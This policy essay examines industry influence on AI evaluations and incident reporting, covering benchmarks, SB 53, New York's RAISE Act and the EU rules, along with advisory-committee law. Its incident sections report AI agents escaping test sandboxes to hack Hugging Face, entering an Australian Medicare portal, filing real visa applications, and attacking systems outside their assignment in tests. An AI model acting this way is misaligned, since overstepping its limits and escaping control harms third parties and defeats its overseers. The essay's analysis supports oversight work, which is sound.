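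Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark, and the results were unfavourable to their developers. The models answered about half of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. They usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

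Scale presents the benchmark as a way to study "uplift", the help that a model gives a novice. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of uplift, which has to be measured by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. A model that answers 67% of the questions correctly adds little if a novice with a search engine would get 60%, but a great deal if the novice alone would get 5%.

Scale sensibly keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. But this means outsiders have to trust the choice of questions, which would be easier if CAISI published the changes it had asked for.

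### Private benchmarks

Much of what the public hears about AI capabilities comes from benchmarks that governments don't run. The ARC Prize Foundation, for instance, runs ARC-AGI-3, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026 the foundation gave two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful public model.

| Software around the model | Score |
|---|---|
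| The foundation's standard software | 62.7% |
| Software using OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

Context management determines what text is available to a model during a long task. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software has to drop or summarise the model's earlier moves. If it drops the move that showed what a switch does, the model has to work that out again. The puzzles and the model were the same, and the software accounted for a difference of more than 37 percentage points.

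The foundation rightly treats the lower figure as the one for comparing models, because it comes from running every developer's model on the same software. For a safety test, the higher figure may be more useful. Criminals won't limit themselves to standard software, so an agency that wants to know the worst a model could do needs to test it with the developer's best tools. If an agency classed any model scoring at least 80% on a hacking test as dangerous, a gap like Astra's would put the model above or below that threshold depending on the software.

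Developers can influence evaluation results more than any advisory committee can, because they choose which software to give the testers. A company that wants to impress investors will supply its best software. If a high score would cause delays, the same company has a reason to withhold that software and let the testers use their own. An agency could reduce the problem by requiring developers to supply the tools they use to produce their published scores.

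FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raised a different worry because OpenAI funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created it, did not make the funding public until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch had kept some problems back for independent tests, and it said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the rest.

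When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This was lower than OpenAI's own result, perhaps because OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it had the opportunity, and the late disclosure made people suspect that it had.

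In 2026 OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks and dropped both. One was SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems OpenAI had helped select. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly could have scored as low as 84%.

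A developer has a motive to find fault with problems that its models fail. An audit of failures also misses checks that wrongly accept bad code, because those cases are counted as successes. But OpenAI also reported that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so earlier scores, including its own, were too high. Epoch later judged the benchmark "Flawed", so OpenAI is not alone in criticizing it.

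Governments sometimes use private benchmarks. CAISI included SWE-bench Verified in a 2025 comparison that ranked models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek below American ones. The faulty checks probably didn't reverse the result, because they would have affected both countries' models and CAISI used many other tests. It is unknown whether the NSA's classified process uses any private benchmark.

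Some weaknesses in today's tests have nothing to do with industry influence. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that older methods check only whether an AI agent finished its task, such as booking the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act.

### Interviews and newspaper counts

Two studies have tried to describe industry influence on AI policy more generally. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report 17 interviews from January and February 2024 with policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and a foundation. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can exert influence and asked which were most relevant to AI.

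| Form of influence | Interviews that named it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 |
| Information overload | 1 |

The last two lines are the most relevant to measurement. Wagner's theory of information capture is about companies that overwhelm an agency with submissions, but the AI experts interviewed were much more worried about companies that disclose too little. One example was that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Another interviewee objected to companies choosing their own measures of harm, such as the diversity of people in generated images, which this person thought captured only a small part of the problem. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with companies over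 technical details to arguing with the military over its own statistics.

Interviews like these can show what informed people believed and where to look for documents, but they can't establish that a company changed a test. The table counts opinions rather than events. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' side is missing. The interviews also predate both the proposed reporting rule and the first US agreements on access to models. Wei and colleagues report that most interviewees did not think US AI policy had been captured, although many worried about the level of industry influence.

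Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to exaggerated claims about technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Of the articles, 25 came from the researchers' own collection and 75 came from a systematic search that they narrowed to Reuters reports.

| | Researchers' own collection | Reuters search |
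|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Lobbying present | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| No mechanism found | 0 | 11 articles |

Lobbying was thirteen times as common in the articles the researchers had collected as in the ones from the search. The companies didn't behave differently in the two groups, so the difference comes from how the articles were selected. This is a good reason not to read the 249 instances as a measure of how much capture there is, which the researchers say they did not try to measure.

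Applying the list also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They resolved the disagreements by discussion, which is a legitimate method, but other readers might reach different answers. Many of the instances also concern copyright, privacy or competition law, which have little to do with what an agency tests.

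The list is useful as a set of things to check. Someone studying DualChem could ask, for example, whether Scale had hired any of the officials it worked with. They would need employment records to find out, because a count of newspaper stories wouldn't show it.

### Findings that developers would not have chosen

UK AISI has continued to publish results, including some that are uncomfortable for the companies that gave it access. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI let the institute test it with the filters for cyber requests switched off. On 28 September 2026, the institute reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model had, without being asked, attacked systems outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*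 (2026).

OpenAI could fairly reply that customers don't get the version without filters, but a developer that controlled the tester would hardly have wanted that number published. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), a team from UK AISI and Oxford, also found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, a worrying result for companies that sell chatbots.

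These reports show that voluntary access can lead to unfavorable findings, but not how often, because the public has no list of the tests that UK AISI ran and did not publish, or of the models that developers held back. Other developers can also see what happened to OpenAI and decide to offer less access.

The developers' main argument for cooperation is that it makes their products safer. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is specific, and a tester without early access would have found the flaws later or not at all. Fenkell makes a similar case for joint work on the tests, saying that Scale knew how to build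 good evaluations while the government knew more about the risks.

Agencies can also publish evaluations too late to help customers choose a model. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 25 days before UK AISI published its report, so the first customers had to make their decision without the report.

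## Reports of frontier AI incidents

Unlike a capability evaluation, an incident report describes what a model did when something went wrong, and the developer usually has the only full record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California had required developers to report critical safety incidents since January, but the state said this one did not meet the threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

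Before 2026, American developers shared information about incidents voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share news of security flaws, attacks on their models and dangerous capabilities, though it was unclear how this worked in practice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an incident as of July 2025. Its working definition included near misses, which could have done harm but didn't.

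### What the laws require

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) contains the reporting duties in New York's RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act imposes a general duty to report incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for developers that sign it.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
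|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
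| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
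| What is published | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Both states also require a warning to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* is the source for the New York fines.

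California and New York define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It is any of the following:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model's escape from control.
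- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Under California's AI safety law, deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable when nobody is harmed. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* misses this and describes the law as covering only physical harm.

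SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but it sets fines only for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer that hid a fatal accident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

The reporting period also starts at different times in the two states. Suppose a company's engineers see suspicious traffic on a Monday, and its lawyers decide three weeks later that it was a critical incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers decided. In New York, the 72 hours would start as soon as the engineers knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which might well be that Monday.

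### How the definition narrowed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, defined incidents much more broadly. It covered events that increased the risk of catastrophe even if they did no damage, such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the controls on it. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), he then convened a group of AI experts whose work became the basis for SB 53.

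| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE, final version of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents without harm | Several kinds | Deception of the developer | Several kinds | Deception of the developer |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Industry opposition probably contributed to the veto, but SB 53 had backers outside industry. A California Legislature analysis lists its sponsors as the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed it. None of this establishes who wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours. Finding out would require dated drafts and the companies' letters.

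One provision of SB 53 partly matches a request from OpenAI. Shortly before Newsom signed the bill, the company wrote to him that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with state safety rules, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι νομοθέτες της Καλιφόρνια ψήφισαν νομοσχέδιο για την ασφάλεια της ΑΙ*, a Greek summary of American press reports. The letter did not mention SB 53. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's, but not with a European one.

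This provision could leave California without the reports, because the federal rule does not have to make developers send the state a copy. New York has the same provision, but developers who use it must send the state their federal reports when they file them.

The New York drafts are better evidence of industry influence. According to Mondaq, the version passed in June 2025 covered incidents in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request. The National Law Review lists the escape of a model's weights and the critical failure of controls among the other incidents it covered. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes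 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the compromise she reached with the sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, which used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions.

The new definitions in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) cut the list of reportable incidents to California's four. The fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the amounts reported in Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. The 72-hour deadline did not change, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The industry gained more from the narrower definition than it would have from a longer deadline, because the deadline applies only to reportable incidents.

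Companies had a reasonable argument for using California's definition, since they would not have to apply two definitions to the same event. The definition benefited them, but it came from a bill sponsored by advocacy groups. It is fair to say that lobbying led New York to adopt the narrower definition, but not that the industry wrote it.

### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents. In the table, "discovery" means the date the developer learned what its model had done.

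| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a US government website | May and August | – | Date not given | October |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | By mid-November |
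| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | EU, by 8 September | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| An OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | – | By 25 September |
| Google confirmed an incident | – | – | – | September |

*A dash marks a date that the published accounts cited here do not give.*

In the visa case, the model was supposed to fill in a practice form. The form failed to load, so the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Officials processed none of the applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

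The table omits many other incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the public had heard of at most about a third of the cases.

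### Would anyone have had to report them?

The Hugging Face breach killed and injured nobody, and the intruders reached only five customer datasets, so it could not have caused $1 billion in damage. The remaining criterion is deception. An agent deceives its developer if it falsifies its activity log, but not if it simply escapes through an unguarded connection. The episode would also have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This is arguable for agents that attacked another company on their own, but the state's reading is more natural.

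New York's law, which uses the same definition, was not yet in force but would probably have led to the same result. Under the version lawmakers passed in June 2025, the breach would very likely have been reportable, because the agents acted without being asked and got past the controls meant to contain them.

The EU's rules are harder to apply. Under the code of practice, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable within five days. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and most of the agents ran on an internal research model. The loss of five datasets may not count as "serious" either. OpenAI notified the EU authorities anyway, and Hennis (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the company may have done more than the Act required.

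| Incident | California | New York, if in force | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach |
| Visa applications | No | No | Probably not |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Hugging Face | Not according to the state; if covered, by 4 August | Probably not; if covered, by 23 July | Possibly, by 25 July |
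| Outside chatbot | Only if the agent deceived OpenAI; then by 5 October | The same condition; then by 23 September | Probably not |

*The dates count from OpenAI's discovery. New York's could be earlier if the company had reason to believe sooner that an incident had occurred.*

Google's incident can't be judged without an account of what its model did. For the others, the reporting deadlines in the two American states hardly matter, because most of those incidents fall outside the definition. The definition excludes near misses, and all five incidents look more like near misses than disasters.

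The early start of the 72-hour clock in New York's law could matter in a case like Hugging Face's, if the law's definition covered it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If OpenAI's staff had seen enough of these signs to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the 72 hours would have started before 20 July.

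### Slow detection and slow reporting

The Australian case is the one in which the delays are easiest to separate. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into data held by Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and into three other systems. The government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. (UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, gives "mid-September".)

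OpenAI learned of the incident in August. If it learned on 1 August, it took 44 days to discover the incident and another 40 to tell the government. If it learned on 31 August, it took 74 days to discover the incident and another 10 to tell the government. In either case, slow detection accounts for more than half of the delay.

A reporting deadline would have eliminated only part of the 84-day delay. A deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have required OpenAI to notify the government 7 to 37 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day deadline would have required notice at most 25 days earlier, and OpenAI met that deadline if it discovered the incident in late August. To shorten the rest of the delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in.

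Developers may also have no duty to report an incident to the victim's country. Neither American state nor the EU requires them to report incidents to Australia. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the privacy consequences minor and said there was no sign that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data. His government nevertheless accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider compulsory reporting.

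Better reporting rules would not have ended the 20 September episode sooner. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected the agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened.

### Secrecy and near misses

Developers and lawmakers have several reasons for keeping reports confidential. A report on a break-in may describe an unfixed security flaw or name a customer who did nothing wrong. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Companies are also likely to write more frankly if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers won't read the reports. Both states therefore exempt the reports from their public records laws.

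Anonymous totals are a poor substitute for individual reports when so few companies are involved. If four developers report three incidents in a year, readers learn almost nothing from the total. But if the state adds that in one incident an agent broke into a company that hosts AI models, anyone who follows the news can name the developer. The state could instead publish each report after the developer has fixed the vulnerability, with the remaining secrets blacked out, as robotaxi companies do with their crash narratives.

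Supporters of a narrow definition argue that a broader one would create too much work and cover events of little relevance. The Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, writing that the bill would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small office. If a developer ran 10,000 tests a day and one in a thousand did something unexpected, it would owe ten reports a day.

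But a regulator could ask only for near misses in which a model entered somebody else's computer systems, and there should be far fewer of those. If OpenAI had more than 80 losses of control and each report took a day to write, one employee could have written them all in a few months. California's form asks only for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Finding the incidents would take more work, but a company should be doing that anyway.

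*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by the research organisation GovAI, argues for a wider reporting duty that covers near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious incidents. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public had learned of that year's incidents from developers, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators.

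GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect a company that reports early and candidly from some of the consequences. The EPA's amnesty for chemical companies, which brought in 11,000 missing studies, is an encouraging precedent. California's lawsuit, however, could discourage candour. The complaint uses what OpenAI told investigators to show how much it had not told the public, and another company might decide to keep fewer records or count its incidents more leniently. A safe harbour need not cover the harm itself, though, since a state could agree not to use the report as evidence and still sue over the break-in.

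In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to broaden SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a "surprising 180", although the bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 was a different one, SB 1047.

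The proposal would fit the Hugging Face case well, and probably the Australian one. It might miss the visa applications, because filling in a public form doesn't bypass any security. It also concerns monitoring, and a company can monitor its models without telling anyone what it finds. Still, monitoring was missing for most of the Australian delay, so the request deserves serious consideration despite suspicion about its timing.

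Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A single national system would spare companies from overlapping rules. Whether the public would learn more depends on the definition of a major incident. The bill's threshold for blocking a model uses the same casualty and damage figures as California's definition of a catastrophic risk. If Congress used that threshold for incident reporting too, companies could leave out most of the incidents from 2026.

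### What the authorities had by December 2026

In 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Members of the public can also report such incidents, so both OpenAI and Hugging Face could have used the system. But the office is required to review only developers' reports and may ignore the others. If it keeps to its reading of the law, its first report could include no critical safety incidents for 2026.

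California learned about OpenAI's other incidents largely from Attorney General Bonta's investigation. Bonta issued a subpoena at the end of September, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Even then, he said, the company had not provided detailed information on dozens of incidents, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, has notified affected organisations, and is being singled out for something every major developer has found.

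Bonta sued for public nuisance and unfair competition rather than for failing to report. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for one unreported incident under SB 53. The court could count violations differently, and the state is also seeking an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

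New York opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers do not have to report incidents to the state until January 2027, and the first yearly totals are due in 2028. The European Commission has OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face but does not have to publish it.

The US government has demanded incident reports but has not passed a law requiring them. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still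 deciding at the end of November how, when and what to report.

On 18 November, Newsom's advisers recommended wider incident reporting and a state power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to act before developers had any new obligations. A Carnegie Endowment report published eight days earlier, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), also urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Since working on that report, one contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Few people have the expertise to write a good incident form, and the state and the developers are hiring from the same small group.

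## Rules meant to keep measurement independent, and how they have worked

Even when an agency and the companies it regulates depend on the same few experts, the law can control who sits on a committee, who pays the person taking the measurements, and who may read the results. The United States has had rules for advisory committees since 1972. The best evidence on payment comes from an experiment with factory inspections in India.

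### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act two years after Senator Metcalf's hearings on the business panels that advised the budget office. The current text (*Federal Advisory Committees*, U.S. Code, 2023) covers any group that the President or an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice, unless every member is a federal employee. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (*Federal Advisory Committee Act*), there are about 1,000 committees in a typical year.

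A committee needs a charter before it can start work. Its membership must be fairly balanced in terms of the "points of view represented and the functions to ...", and no special interest may inappropriately influence its advice. The agency must announce meetings in advance and generally let the public attend. A federal official with the power to adjourn the meeting must also attend. The committee keeps detailed minutes, and anyone can read its papers unless an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies.

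Under these rules, a conservation group could have learned of the 1964 meeting on the waste-water survey, attended it and argued for a seat on the panel, but the budget office could still have refused to approve the survey form.

The Act does not apply to committees of the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Reserve or the National Academy of Sciences, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt the office's committees on security grounds. It also covers only groups, so it does not apply when an agency consults ten companies in ten separate meetings. Coglianese and colleagues recommend such private conversations for getting an industry to disclose awkward facts.

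In 2010 President Obama told agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists to advisory committees. Companies could still send other employees, such as a chief engineer, who would know more than a lobbyist and might want the same things.

### Who may sue over an unbalanced committee

Metcalf tested the balance rule himself in March 1975, when he and a private citizen, Robert Clarke Brown, sued over the National Petroleum Council, which advised the Interior Department on oil and gas. About 140 of the council's 155 members had ties to the petroleum industry, and the industry paid almost all of its costs except for some support services. The department replied that the council was balanced because it represented every part of the industry.

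In *Metcalf v. National Petroleum Council* (1977), the D.C. Circuit assumed, without deciding, that the industry biased the council's advice. It dismissed the case because neither Metcalf nor Brown had standing, which requires a concrete injury to the person suing. They had claimed that biased advice would raise fuel prices, hold back other sources of energy and lead to oil spills on beaches. The court called these injuries speculative, and at least some were. Brown, for example, complained about the smell of oil pumps near Mount Gilead, Ohio, but did not identify any advice from the council that had put them there.

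Metcalf had a better argument as a senator. His subcommittee relied on the Interior Department, which relied on the council, so any bias in the council would reach him indirectly. The court answered that he had other sources, and it found it rather odd that he insisted on relying on advice he did not believe. It also did not want judges to continually supervise committee membership, which it thought Congress could do better.

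Congress can abolish a committee or change its rules, but it had not passed Metcalf's bill to reserve a third of the seats for members of the public. The ruling therefore left the balance rule hard to enforce. A one-sided committee is likely to do harm by discouraging a survey or narrowing a question, so everybody loses a little information, but hardly anyone can prove a personal injury from figures that nobody collected.

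Later plaintiffs had mixed results. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, the D.C. Circuit ruled against public-interest groups that had challenged the make-up of a food-safety committee, but the three judges could not agree on an approach. Judge Silberman thought the groups lacked standing and that the claim was not one for a court to decide. Judge Friedman thought the groups had failed to prove their case, and Judge Edwards dissented in part. In 2007, however, the same court revived an environmental group's suit over the pesticide atrazine after a lower court had dismissed it for lack of standing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Johnson* (2007).

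Plaintiffs have a clearer injury when they ask for records. In 2025 the Energy Department gathered a group of climate sceptics to make a scientific case against the endangerment finding, the EPA's legal basis for limiting greenhouse gases. Two advocacy groups sued. *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* (Clark, 2025) reported that the government stopped contesting their claim in December and that a judge ordered it to hand over the records. The following month the judge declared that the group had been subject to the Act. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that he accepted disclosure as a sufficient remedy for the missing information.

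Officials picked that group, so the case is weak evidence about industry influence, but it does show how late the remedy can arrive. The department had already disbanded the group, and the administration had based its proposal to repeal the finding on the group's report, according to *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) by the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the plaintiffs.

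### Panels run by contractors

An agency can also get a panel's advice without creating a committee under the Act. In 1988 the FDA hired FASEB, a federation of biomedical research societies, to advise it on food safety. In one of its orders, the FDA told FASEB to assemble an expert panel, with members from universities, industry, consumer groups and government as appropriate. FASEB chose seven experts, who met in January 1989, partly in public and partly in private. The publication Food Chemical News and two consumer groups sued to open the meetings.

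They won at first. The trial judge reasoned that the FDA had established the panel by requiring it in the contract, and was using it because the agency wanted its advice. Three months later, in a case about the lawyers who vet candidates for federal judgeships, the Supreme Court read the word "utilized" much more narrowly, to cover roughly only those groups that officials could manage.

In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the D.C. Circuit applied that reading and ruled for the FDA. FASEB had proposed the panel, picked its members and set its agenda, and would write the final report. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted that Congress had deliberately left contractors out of the Act, probably because government purchasing rules already dealt with their conflicts of interest.

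Those purchasing rules can keep out a contractor with a financial stake in the answer, but they don't require a contractor to open its meetings to the public. Under the ruling, the Act would probably have covered the liaison committees on pulp and smelter pollution, because the air pollution agency set them up itself. The Act probably would not have applied if the engineering firms had recruited the same company men and run the same meetings. Today, it may not apply to the experts who worked on DualChem, the chemistry test for AI models, if Scale AI chose them and CAISI did not manage their work.

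The EPA won a similar case in 1999. Toxicologist Daniel Byrd had challenged a panel that an EPA contractor convened to review benzene's cancer risk, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Byrd v. EPA* (1999). In January 2000, the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, proposed adding the courts' approach to its rules as a test of "actual management and control". An agency that wants a private panel therefore has a reason to supervise it less.

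### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure their air and water pollution. The state's High Court created the system in 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for a false report.

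Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed a private auditor. Most were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the reformed system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one.

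The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool that the researchers had raised. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit would usually have cost.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The paper calls these repeat visits backchecks.
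4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at plants in the old system, where the auditors were not expecting them. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the backchecks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. If the auditors' readings had clustered just under the limit because plants were controlling their pollution carefully, the backchecks would have clustered there too.

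The next table covers all the main air and water pollutants.

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to backchecks | Falsely reported as within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29% |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5% |

*Share of readings, calculated from the paper's regression results and rounded.*

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors might have volunteered for the new system, but 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems in the second year, and the same firm was more willing to report a violation when the plant wasn't its customer. (When the researchers compared the same firms' readings directly with backchecks, the result pointed the same way but was less certain.)

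Pollution also fell at plants in the reformed system. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions again and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at plants in the old system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped.

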